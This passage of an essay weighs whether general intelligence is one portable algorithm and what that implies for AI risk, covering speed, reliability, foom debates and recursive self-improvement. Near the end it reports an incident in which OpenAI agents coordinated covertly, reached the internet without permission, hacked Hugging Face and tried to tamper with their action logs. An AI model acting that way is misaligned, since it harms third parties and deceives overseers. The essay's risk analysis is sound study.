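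Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, uses Fodor's idea to argue against quick routes to AGI. He thinks general intelligence has to meet requirements at several levels, including computation, evolution, law and economics. Since nobody can reduce one level to another, he concludes that no single advance in the design of AI systems can produce AGI. But Fodor's point is about descriptions, and a change at one level can still cause changes at another. Nobody can reduce economics to engineering, yet the shipping container transformed world trade. One change to a system's design could similarly help it meet several of Bakshi's requirements.

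William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raised a more serious objection in 1999. They argued that multiple realisability looks obvious only because philosophers describe mental states roughly and brains in detail. Described roughly, octopuses and humans both get hungry, but they also both have brains. Described in detail, an octopus's hunger differs from a person's in its causes and effects. Similarly, if intelligence just means solving a wide range of problems, many kinds of machine could have it, but they would not necessarily solve the problems in the same way.

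The computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes simulation from emulation. One system simulates another's behaviour if it computes the same function by any method, and emulates it if it also uses the same algorithm, and perhaps the same way of storing data. By these definitions, merge sort simulates bubble sort without emulating it. A universal Turing machine emulates other machines because it follows their instructions. Rapaport thinks that most AI researchers want only to simulate human thinking, and they could succeed completely without finding the algorithm that people use.

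Putnam later used multiple realisability to argue against his own theory. In 1988 he argued that different programs can produce the same mental state, just as different materials can run the same program. Two people can both believe that there are cats in the neighbourhood even if their brains process the information differently. If he was right, the argument that thinking doesn't require neurons also shows that it doesn't require any particular algorithm. That would weaken the claim that general problem-solving is one procedure, but it wouldn't make a thinking machine harder to build.

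### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron in a woman's brain with an electronic device that responds to signals from neighbouring cells exactly as the neuron did, with the same delays. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so she speaks and moves as she would have without the surgery. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one by one. Her behaviour never changes, so the electronic brain can solve every problem she could.

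Zenon Pylyshyn described a version of this thought experiment in 1980, and David Chalmers later used it to argue about consciousness. The argument about intelligence is easier to make because it concerns only what the woman can do. There is also a little experimental evidence. In 2000 Attila Szücs and colleagues connected an electronic neuron to living cells from a circuit that moves a lobster's stomach. The cells had lost their regular rhythm when the researchers isolated them from the rest of the circuit, and the electronic neuron restored it.

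A human brain is much harder to copy than a lobster's stomach circuit. Its neurons grow new connections, respond to hormones and release chemicals that affect many cells at once. A device that copied only their electrical signals might leave a person able to talk normally but unable to learn. Engineers could add these functions, but if some of them required living tissue, the argument that thinking can be separated from the body would fail. Small errors are less of a problem, because connections between neurons often fail to pass on a signal and the brain must already tolerate some unreliability.

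If the argument works, it supports the claims that general problem-solving can exist apart from neurons and that a machine can do it. It doesn't support the claim that general problem-solving has a compact description, because the surgeon has copied every connection, and describing them all takes about 70 quadrillion bits, or nearly 9,000 terabytes, by Michael Nielsen's estimate. She also hasn't learned how her patient thinks by copying them.

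The argument also doesn't show that the electronic brain could run faster. It requires each device to have the same delays as the neuron it replaces, because a device that responded a million times sooner would disrupt the cells around it. The surgeon could speed everything up only after replacing the last neuron, and even then the woman's eyes, ears and muscles would work at their old pace.

### One string of bits, two robots

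Some critics think it is a mistake to talk about the intelligence of software at all. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that because a program does nothing until a machine interprets it, any claim about how well the program alone performs is subjective. He calls the mistake "computational dualism", after René Descartes's theory that mind and body are separate substances. Bennett thinks that in modern AI, software has taken the place of the mind and hardware the place of the body.

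For example, two robots might each run two-bit programs. The first bit determines what the robot does when the way ahead is clear, and the second what it does when a wall is in front of it. In robot A, 0 means "go forward" and 1 means "turn right". In robot B, the meanings are reversed.

When robot A runs the program 01, it behaves sensibly, going forward when it can and turning when it reaches a wall. Robot B, running the same program, turns on the spot while the way is clear and, if it ends up facing a wall, pushes against it forever. It would be absurd to ask whether 01 by itself is a good program for getting around a room.

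Bennett writes the general case as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the interpreter and f₃ is the world in which the system pursues its goals. Performance depends on all three. His main example is AIXI, whose success depends on the choice of reference machine.

A functionalist can accept all this, because the algorithm is the rule "go forward if the way is clear, and otherwise turn right", not the string of bits. Robot A follows this rule when it runs 01, and robot B follows it when it runs 10. People can compare the rule with others without knowing how either robot encodes it, but they have to specify the kind of room, since the rule would be useless in a room with a staircase. So Bennett's argument works against the claim that a file is intelligent, but not against the claim that intelligence is a procedure that different machines can run.

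Although an observer chooses how to interpret a robot's states, whether the robot follows a rule is a fact about the robot. John Searle argued that if an observer may assign any meaning to any physical state, then the molecules in his wall are running WordStar, an early word processor. Chalmers and others replied that a system runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs. Robot A would have turned if someone had put a wall in front of it, whereas nothing in Searle's wall would have changed in the right way if someone had typed a different letter.

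Bennett also objects to Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "immortal" computation, in which a program outlives the computer it runs on. Bennett says such computations have never existed, unless there is a Platonic realm of pure mathematics, because software is only a configuration of hardware. But a program can outlive a computer without a Platonic realm if it is copied to another one first, just as a song can outlive its singers if someone else learns it. Hinton means that engineers can copy a trained network's settings to a thousand new computers and get the same behaviour from each, which they can't do with a person.

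A physical theory of intelligence doesn't have to tie it to one material either. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work a system does for each unit of information it irreversibly processes. This definition applies both to chemicals in a brain and to electric charge in a chip. The theory is very speculative, and Fagan extends it as far as gravity.

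Bennett's alternative treats the mind as part of the environment. He starts with the finite set of facts that a particular physical system can register, which he calls its vocabulary. He measures how much a rule allows instead of how short it is. Suppose a child's grandmother has let her eat apples and pears. "You may eat fruit" fits these examples and forbids less than "you may eat apples and pears", so Bennett would call it the weaker rule. He proves that, for a fixed vocabulary, choosing the weakest rule that fits the examples gives a learner the best chance of being right about new cases. In the abstract of *How to Build Conscious Machines* (Bennett, 2025), he reports experiments in which this method generalised at 110% to 500% of the rate of choosing the simplest rule.

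Bennett's method is less objective than he suggests, because a different vocabulary would change how much each rule allows. He can reply that the vocabulary is a physical fact about the system, not a theorist's choice. But he also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, reasoning that nothing in the environment favors one goal over another. Goldblum and colleagues found that the problems people actually meet are far from a random sample.

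None of this makes machine intelligence impossible, and Bennett doesn't claim that it does. In his thesis he argues that hardware is another layer, which physics interprets the way hardware interprets software. The same is then true of brains, since neurons can't move a hand without muscles, bones and the laws of motion. He thinks living things adapt better than today's computers because they leave more of the adapting to lower layers. An animal's cells adjust to their surroundings, while a chip's transistors stay as they were made. This is a reason to expect some materials to be better than others for building intelligent systems, but not to conclude that only one will work.

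### Is intelligence beyond mathematics?

A more radical objection is that nobody could ever write the program. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument of a book they published in 2022. They are materialists, and they say that their argument has nothing to do with the speed of computers or what engineers make them from. It runs roughly as follows:

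1. Computers can only carry out algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and approximately.
4. So no program can reproduce the behaviour that makes people intelligent.

The most technical part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if what happens to one individual over a long time matches the average across all individuals. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler starts with $100, and each round multiplies her money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth across all possible gamblers grows by 5% a round, to about $13,000 after 100 rounds. But a gambler who wins exactly half of those rounds ends up with about 50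 cents, because a win and a loss together multiply her money by 0.9.

Landgrebe and Smith think human life is non-ergodic in a much deeper way. A machine-learning system's guarantees depend on the assumption that future data will come from the same source as its training data. If people and their surroundings keep changing, that assumption is false, and good results in the past don't guarantee good results in the future.

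The gamble is non-ergodic, but a pocket calculator is enough to work out both its average and its typical result. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that it is much simpler than a real complex system. The difficulty in modelling a real system, then, is that its rules may change in ways nobody can foresee, not that it is non-ergodic. But as with Hume's problem of induction, people have no guarantees about the future either.

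Rapaport, who teaches at the same university as Smith, had replied to the book in 2023. He points out that "cannot" could mean that no known mathematics can model complex systems, or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the stronger claim, and compare it with Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But Turing derived a contradiction from assuming that such a program exists, and they offer no such proof. They mostly argue that existing methods fail, and they cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, though their descendants invented it.

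He also doubts that AGI needs a perfect model of anything. People build steam engines without being able to calculate everything that happens inside them. They manage daily life with a very incomplete picture of the world, and a complete one would only overwhelm them. Human intelligence covers a range, and an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within that range, not reproduce a particular person molecule by molecule.

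The new paper doesn't really answer this. Landgrebe and Smith write that they "do not think" the human mind can create the mathematics required, which is a prediction about mathematicians, not a theorem. They have a good reply to the argument that AGI must be possible because a computer could in principle simulate every particle in a brain. Such a simulation would require knowing the initial state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the equations for all of them, and nobody has any idea how to obtain these. They add that even an exact simulation wouldn't predict what happens in an open environment. This point is weak, because a person can't predict that either, and an exact simulation of an intelligent person would presumably be as intelligent as she is.

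The brain is also the biggest problem for Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They say that people respond well to non-ergodic situations without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. But evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it, so a physical system can have this ability even if nobody can model it. They would answer that a computer, unlike a brain, needs a model. Engineers do need a model of the training method, and they have one, but they don't need a model of everything the network learns. DeepMind's engineers, for example, didn't have to model good Go strategy before AlphaZero could learn it.

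Landgrebe and Smith also argue that high benchmark scores prove little. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming benchmark and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Leading models also reproduced some official solutions, probably because they had seen them in training. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests can't prove AGI impossible, but they predict that models will fail on material that differs from their training data. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against this prediction.

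### Mistaking the model for the brain

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta is also impressed by how complicated the brain is, but she thinks this means neuroscience never describes it as it really is, as Burnston (2024) explains in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*. No two of the brain's billions of neurons are exactly alike, and the brain changes all the time. Scientists therefore have to simplify, and they mostly study parts of the brain under artificial conditions. The patterns they find are reproducible, but depend partly on what they chose to leave out.

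One of Chirimuuta's historical examples is reflex theory. Physiologists found simple reflexes in the spinal cord and tried to explain all behaviour as combinations of them. The theory led to good experiments, but opponents argued that the brain as a whole doesn't work that way. She thinks the comparison with a computer is another useful simplification. It lets scientists ignore most of a neuron's chemistry and concentrate on the information the neuron processes. But the method's success doesn't show that the brain is a computer, or that the chemistry doesn't matter. In her view, people confuse a model with the thing it represents when they argue that computers could be conscious because they might have the same functional organisation as brains.

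This is a good objection to one argument for the single-algorithm thesis. Even if an algorithm predicts how cells in the visual cortex respond, the cortex may not contain that algorithm, or may contain other important things too. The algorithm might be one of several simplified descriptions that all work.

Burnston agrees with much of this but thinks Chirimuuta's idea of computation is too narrow. She objects that the brain isn't organised into algorithmic stages, but many neuroscientists now use "computation" for continuous changes in the activity of large groups of neurons, which don't require such stages. He also points out that she makes unqualified claims about reality herself, such as that the real brain could not be a computer. She can't justify that claim if every description of the brain is a simplification.

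Chirimuuta's objection also bears on a theory of intelligence by François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he proposes the "kaleidoscope hypothesis", that the world consists of a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning" in endless combinations, just as a kaleidoscope makes endless patterns from a few glass beads. He thinks intelligence consists of extracting reusable abstractions from experience and quickly recombining them to deal with new situations. For example, someone from the 17th century who saw a jet might call it a loud metal bird that doesn't flap its wings.

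Chollet says that these similarities are in the world as well as in our minds. Electromagnetism resembles gravity, for instance, and all animals have similar structures because of their shared origins. Chirimuuta's work suggests instead that the similarities depend partly on what people choose to ignore. Chollet compares electricity to water in a pipe, for example. This helps students understand current and pressure, but water pours out of a cut pipe, while cutting a wire stops the current. Whether electricity and water contain the same "atom" depends on which of these facts one cares about.

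Chollet's account of intelligence can survive this criticism, because a person who recombines imperfect analogies can still solve new problems as long as she notices when they fail. The criticism does threaten the idea that there is a short, correct list of atoms for any intelligent system to find. Without such a list, two systems could both be good at abstraction and build quite different collections of abstractions. Even if the list exists, Chollet's theory is closer to a description of the problem than to an algorithm, because "efficiently extract and recombine abstractions" doesn't explain how to do it.

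### Ten million times faster

The usual argument that machines could think faster than people is based on a comparison of neurons with chips. Nick Bostrom, for example, writes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas a processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. A machine that thought ten million times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in about three seconds.

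This assumes that the machine uses the same algorithm, or one that doesn't need many more steps. Sorting a million items takes about 25,000 times as many comparisons with bubble sort as with merge sort. A computer using bubble sort would therefore finish later than one using merge sort, even if it were 10,000 times faster. The machine's algorithm can also be the more efficient one, as when a calculator multiplies two numbers with far fewer operations than a brain needs.

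The comparison also leaves out how much a brain does at once. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that people can recognise a picture in about half a second, although each neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond. That allows only about a hundred steps in a row, so the brain must do a huge amount of work in each step.

Suppose that simulating one second of thought means updating each of the brain's 100 trillion connections 200 times, or 2 × 10¹⁶ updates in total. A single 2 GHz processor that made one update per cycle would need 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, even though its clock is ten million times faster than the brain's rate of 200 updates a second.

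Engineers can use more chips to increase speed. A leading AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so 20 of them could keep up with a brain if each update took one operation. They would probably need many more, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Running ten million times faster than a brain would take at least 200 million chips, and they couldn't exchange signals quickly enough. A step that takes a neuron five milliseconds would have to finish in half a nanosecond, and light travels only 15 centimetres in that time.

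A thousandfold speed-up is much more plausible. On the same assumptions, it would take about 20,000 chips, and light could travel 1.5 kilometres in the time available for each step, which is enough to cross a data centre. A year's thinking would then take just under nine hours. So the argument exaggerates how fast a copied brain could run, but a thousandfold speed-up would still be a huge advantage. A system with a different algorithm might be faster or slower, and we can't infer which from the speed of neurons.

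Faster thinking doesn't speed up everything else. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 50 spent thinking and 50 waiting for cells to grow and colleagues to reply. If the thinking took no time, the project would still take 50 days, making it only twice as fast. If thinking took up 90 of the 100 days, the project could go up to ten times as fast. A fast thinker might also reduce the waiting by choosing better experiments or running several at once. But a study of a drug's effects on patients after five years would still take that long. Mathematics and chess involve hardly any waiting, so the argument about speed works best for subjects like these.

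### Getting it right

An algorithm for addition gives the right sum when followed exactly, but a child using it may forget to carry the one. Even small error rates matter in long procedures. If a system makes a mistake in one step in 1,000 and never corrects it, it will finish a 100-step task correctly 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time. If it corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its success rate on the 1,000-step task rises to 90%.

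How reliable an AGI needs to be depends on what people want from it. Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith's demand that self-driving cars have "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". He replies that human drivers fall far short of that standard, and that the important question is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, provides the best-known measurements of how success depends on the length of a task. It records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, many of them in programming, and estimates the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the estimates were at least 16 hours for 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes for 80%, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) and the Forecasting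 Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). These are human working times, and the model may finish much sooner. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the gap between the two estimates could be larger than it looks.

A steady rate of slips, as in the example of the 1,000 steps, doesn't fully explain the gap. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a model of this kind, in which an AI's chance of still being on track halves over each fixed period. If an AI that worked this way had a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task, it would have an 80% chance of completing a task of 5 hours 9 minutes. The measured figure for Claude Mythos Preview is only 3 hours 6 minutes, so it fails at short tasks more often than a steady rate of slips would predict.

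A likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in how hard they are for the model. It might complete four out of five three-hour tasks every time and never complete the fifth, because it isn't able to do it. Or it might be able to do all five but make a mistake in carrying out one attempt in five. Both would give a score of 80%, but only the second would show that the model carries out procedures unreliably. Testers could distinguish the two cases by giving the model each task many times.

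Most of these failures are not caused by unreliable chips. A computer carries out a network's multiplications and additions almost perfectly, but the network can still misinterpret an instruction or lose track of its task. Likewise, a laptop that never makes an arithmetical error can run a terrible chess program. So the argument that machines will be reliable because they execute algorithms exactly is mistaken, since it applies only to the calculations inside the network and not to the network's task.

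High reliability may also be much further away than one would guess from the 80% figure. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through Claude Mythos Preview's two figures, reaches 95% success at tasks of about half an hour and 99% at tasks of about four minutes. This extrapolation is very rough, and a few faulty tasks could cause much of the drop in task length. People also fail at some long tasks, so the fair comparison is with their success rate, not 100%.

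A system can be useful without being reliable when a program can check its answers. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, ten independent attempts will include at least one success 99.9% of the time, and the checker can pick it out. This works well for mathematical proofs in a formal language, but much less well for moving an elderly parent to another country, where there may be only one attempt and nobody finds out for months whether it went well. Repeated attempts don't help if the model lacks the right procedure, because it will fail every time.

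## Which arguments about AI risk depend on a single algorithm?

Some arguments about AI risk assume that general intelligence is one procedure, or a short one. Others assume only that programs can do particular things well. For example, a program that broke into one in ten of the hospital networks it attacked would be dangerous even though it usually failed, and even if it didn't think by a single algorithm.

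| Argument | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| One discovery could suddenly make machines better at everything. | Unity and compactness, at least for the method of learning |
| A machine has general intelligence completely or not at all. | Unity |
| A very capable AI will behave like an ideally rational agent. | Existence, in the strong sense that there is a well-defined ideal |
| Machines could think far faster than people. | Speed, for whatever procedures they use |
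| AI could speed up AI research, which would produce better AI. | Programs can do much of that research. |
| People could use AI to cause great harm. | Programs can do something dangerous well. |
| People could lose control of AI agents. | Programs can pursue goals in a fairly wide range of situations. |

All of these arguments require some form of portability, since a machine must have the abilities attributed to it. But the last three don't depend on whether one procedure or a thousand produces those abilities.

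### Architecture or content?

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about sudden progress in AI. They debated again in person in 2011, and Hanson added a post in 2014, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is their word for an AI that far surpasses human ability in a very short time.) Their posts later became a book.

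Yudkowsky thought that a single project might produce an AI that improved its own design, used the better design to find more improvements, and left the rest of the world behind within weeks or even hours. One of his reasons was that evolution had little time to separate humans from chimpanzees, so a few changes to the brain's architecture probably account for most of the difference between them.

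Hanson thought that a system's ability comes mainly from content, the huge number of particular things it knows. He sided with Douglas Lenat, who had concluded that programs learn slowly because they know so little. Many people gather content, copy it from each other and sell it, so Hanson expected AI to improve across the whole economy rather than in one laboratory.

Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views have both found support since then. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, learned Go without any human games. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky counted this in his favour, because a simple design had replaced a lot of accumulated knowledge about Go. Hanson replied that Go is only one task. Language models are a more mixed case. Their basic training method is short, but most of what they know comes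 from text that people wrote over centuries. One company could absorb that text without buying it piece by piece, because it was already on the internet. Even so, getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took years of building bigger models.

### Yudkowsky against the "essence of intelligence"

Yudkowsky (2002) blamed AI's earlier failures on the search for a "single essence of intelligence", which suggests that he did not believe in a single algorithm of thought. He made this argument in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a paper he wrote for Goertzel and Pennachin's book on AGI.

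Yudkowsky called this mistake "physics envy". AI researchers hoped to explain the mind the way physicists explain many phenomena with one equation, so they kept testing one idea at a time and throwing it away. He described intelligence as a "supersystem" of parts that depend on each other, many of which do internal jobs and have no purpose of their own in the outside world. The heart, for example, supplies the oxygen the body needs to keep working, but it isn't an organ for catching prey. He expected even the first, primitive AI to need many such parts.

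Yudkowsky still listed self-improvement among the advantages that machines could have over evolved minds, and this fits his idea of intelligence as a supersystem better than one might expect. He imagines that an eye needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene occurred independently in 20% of people, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye (0.2⁵). He uses this to explain why all members of a species share its complex organs, but it also suggests how progress could be sudden even if the system being built is complex. An engineer who had built four of five parts that only work together would have no working system until the fifth was ready.

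A jump in ability doesn't strictly require a compact system, because it could also happen if the last missing part of a very complicated one arrived all at once. However, eyes evolved through simpler eyes that could also see, and companies likewise prefer to build systems that are useful at every stage. Yudkowsky also revised many of his views after 2002, so the paper isn't conclusive evidence of what he assumed in 2008.

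### The missing recipe

Compactness would still make a jump much more likely, as the history of superconductors illustrates. Superconductors conduct electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. Between 1911 and 1973, physicists raised the highest temperature at which one worked from 4 to 23 degrees above absolute zero. Two new ceramics then raised the record to 35 degrees in 1986 and 93 in early 1987. The recipes were short, and once researchers knew them, laboratories everywhere could make the ceramics.

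If general intelligence depends on a short algorithm that nobody has found, AI might look unimpressive until someone finds it. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010), Anna Salamon, Stephen Rayhawk and János Kramár asked whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, or have to be a collection of special cases. If simple principles are enough, they argued, human-level AI is more likely to come from a conceptual breakthrough and with little warning, and AI systems may then improve quickly beyond the human level. But people would also have a better chance of understanding such a system well enough to show that it was safe.

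In 2018, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reviewed about a dozen arguments for a jump around the arrival of AGI, including this one. It found none of them a convincing reason to think a jump much more likely for AGI than for other technologies. It later examined 38 historical trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, including the second ceramic. Such jumps do happen, but they are unlikely enough that expecting one takes a strong argument.

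A short algorithm can also take a long time to produce strong results. The standard method for training neural networks fits on a page and has been well known since 1986. It didn't clearly beat its rivals at recognising photographs until 2012, when researchers had enough computing power and labelled pictures. The first superconducting ceramics didn't depend on additional resources in this way. A new algorithm would therefore cause the largest jump if the computers and data it needed were already in data centres.

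In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that intelligence has a fairly simple, undiscovered core, a learning method like the one in the human cortex, and that large language models don't have it. He thinks that once someone discovers it, very little further research will be needed to get from a system that seems irrelevant to one that far exceeds human ability. He claims only that the learning method is simple, not the knowledge an adult acquires with it, so most of the evidence that minds are complicated doesn't count against his argument.

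The evidence from the brain fits Byrnes's view but doesn't establish it, since the genome has room for many separate learning mechanisms. The success of existing methods is a bigger problem for his view. Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in 2026 AI helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Byrnes could be right that a better method exists, but it would now have to overtake systems that already do research mathematics, and people would be less likely to mistake it for something irrelevant.

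### Is generality all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI risk, thinks a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, with nothing in between. He compares it to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program given enough time and memory. A set of rules that falls even slightly short of this can never handle whole classes of problems.

Ruthenis thinks humans have a similar property, because they can form a model of any new kind of thing and plan with it. For example, people can think of traders as a market, or a series of chess moves as a strategy, and learn the rules each follows. If he is right, safety tests on today's systems will reveal little about an AI that has gained this property. It would also be impossible to build an AI that was a brilliant engineer but lacked the ability to scheme, since both abilities would come from the same source.

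Ruthenis's critics point out that even very simple systems can be Turing-complete. Rule 110, for example, is just a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Ruthenis replies that general intelligence is a planning algorithm that uses Turing-completeness, not Turing-completeness itself. But AIXI is exactly this kind of planner, and the programs that approximate it have mastered only tiny games.

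Another critic suggests how ability could look all or nothing even if its causes were gradual. Suppose each idea a system has leads, on average, to r further ideas. Counting the first idea, the total is then 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. When r rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the total goes from 2 to 2.5. When it rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the total doubles from 5 to 10, and when r reaches 1 the total has no limit. Somebody who looked only at the results would see a threshold, though nothing inside the system had changed suddenly.

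Ruthenis's view also has trouble explaining why crossing the line to generality would make a machine so dangerous. If humans have already crossed it, a machine that did the same might be no more able to take over the world than a human is. He would have to add that machines can think faster, copy themselves or keep improving, and those abilities would be worrying whether or not generality is all or nothing.

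Recent test scores don't fit a sharp line very well. OpenAI's models improved very fast on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but in the standard harness their scores rose from low to fairly high, not from zero to 100%. The claim about engineers and schemers is also doubtful, since plenty of people who excel at mathematics are hopeless at manipulating others.

### Momentum, fitness and the ideal agent

Salamon and colleagues' question came up again in September 2018. *Something like realism about rationality* recounts that Richard Ngo then gave the name "realism about rationality" to the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a simple formula, while fitness depends on countless details, and Ngo suspected that intelligence is like fitness. He didn't count AIXI as evidence against this, for the same reason he wouldn't call physics a simple description of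 biology.

Abram Demski, who was studying the mathematical foundations of rational agents, replied that he too thought rationality was closer to fitness, and that this made little difference to his work. Biologists can't calculate a polar bear's fitness from first principles, but they would be much worse off without the theory of evolution. Theories of rationality might help people understand AI in the same way.

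Ngo then restated his objection. He accepted that there might be a good theory of intelligence, but doubted that intelligence makes sense in the limit, as "perfect rationality". Einstein learned a lot from imagining what happens near the speed of light, he said, but it is much less clear what anyone could learn from imagining a perfectly fit animal, because it is unclear whether such an animal would live forever or have infinitely many young. Demski partly agreed, but said that much of his field's work consisted of adapting the ideal to realistic conditions, for example by asking how an agent with limited computing power should reason about mathematics.

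One family of arguments about AI risk depends on the restated version. Some people reason that a perfectly rational agent would have completely consistent preferences and maximise a single quantity, so an AI will do the same as it becomes more capable. That inference fails if there is no such perfectly rational agent for AIs to approach. A more modest argument still holds for messy agents as well as perfect ones. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so an AI with any of a wide range of goals might try to get them.

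The rest of the dispute is mostly about which research will help. Rohin Shah, another participant, objected that an imprecise theory is hard to build on. Electronics is precise enough that programmers can ignore voltages, but engineers can't build layers of abstraction on a theory like evolution in the same way. Someone could accept this objection, give up on a mathematical theory of agents, and remain just as worried about AI.

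### Many services instead of one mind

The engineer K. Eric Drexler offered an alternative to the single powerful agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects general ability to take the form of many AI services, each of which does a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or checking another service's work. One such task is developing new services, so this arrangement is like the earlier example of the company with 10,000 specialists, but with the specialist in learning included from the start.

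In Drexler's picture, AI can improve AI without any system improving itself. One service proposes a better training method, another tests it, a third writes the code, and people decide what to build. The collection could eventually do everything a superintelligent agent could do, even though no part of it plans to change the world. Most of the consequences of AGI would then follow without unity or compactness.

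An obvious objection is that people will want agents. Moving a parent to another country is easier with one assistant that remembers everything than with forty services that each know only part of the situation. The market partly matches what Drexler described. Companies mostly sell general models rather than narrow services, but they run many copies at once and give each a limited task.

### Dangerous without being general

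Some kinds of misuse require very little generality in a program. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported changing a drug-discovery program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including known nerve agents. Nobody made the molecules, which would have been another difficult step. The program couldn't hold a conversation or play chess, and the danger didn't depend on whether its method resembled any other method.

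Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that unevenness can make misuse worse. Attack and defence might keep pace with each other in computer security, where both are digital. But a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into one person after another. An AI equally good at designing both would still help the attacker more. So would an AI that became good at biology before its developers learned to prevent misuse.

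Chan and colleagues' main example of losing control is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had given about 1,200 of its agents hacking tests that each was supposed to complete alone. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They did this even though their abilities were limited, and Chan and colleagues mention that even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

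The incident also weakens the hope that dividing work into small tasks will keep AI under control, since the agents still communicated with each other. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's view, because the agents were general models, and a specialised service, such as a program that can only translate contracts, would have had no use for a message board.

Chan and colleagues add a third kind of risk, the erosion of checks on power. For example, a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. Superiority in a few fields, such as hacking and weapons research, might be enough.

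### Can AI research feed on itself?

The argument from gradual acceleration depends even less on a single algorithm of thought than the argument from misuse by a general agent does. It requires only that AI be skilled at AI research, so that better AI speeds up further improvements to AI. Scott Alexander's example of a strongman's box of steroids, in his reply to the charge of Platonism, likewise requires only the ability that sustains the feedback loop. Economists have begun to measure how strong the loop in AI research is.

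Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if a company stopped adding people and computing power. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which do more research, which produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

```
(return to research) × (extra research per point of capability) × (points per unit of efficiency) > 1
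```

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the first factor to 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the amount of research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The third factor is about 6.5, so making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must lead to at least 1% more research, or about 15% more per point.

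Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual return at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive, which is about what 16 successive gains of 9% would produce. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey's figure is very likely too high, so the true return was probably even further below 15%, but they also think the return is rising.

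The calculation doesn't depend on how the models do research. Cunningham and colleagues expect "narrow" capabilities, such as writing faster code, to accelerate before "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They also describe how this unevenness could turn an explosion into a brief spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half of the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI cuts the computing for that process to a tenth, the total falls to 55%. Even if the process came to need no computing at all, the total would fall only to 50%.

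In a later analysis, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) considers the loop more likely. Earlier models usually treated researchers as interchangeable, so that enough beginners could replace any expert. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead divides research into many tasks. AI has to become capable of more of them and more efficient at those it can already do. It needs both because a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks as AI becomes more capable, and the tasks that still need people delay the rest however efficient AI becomes.

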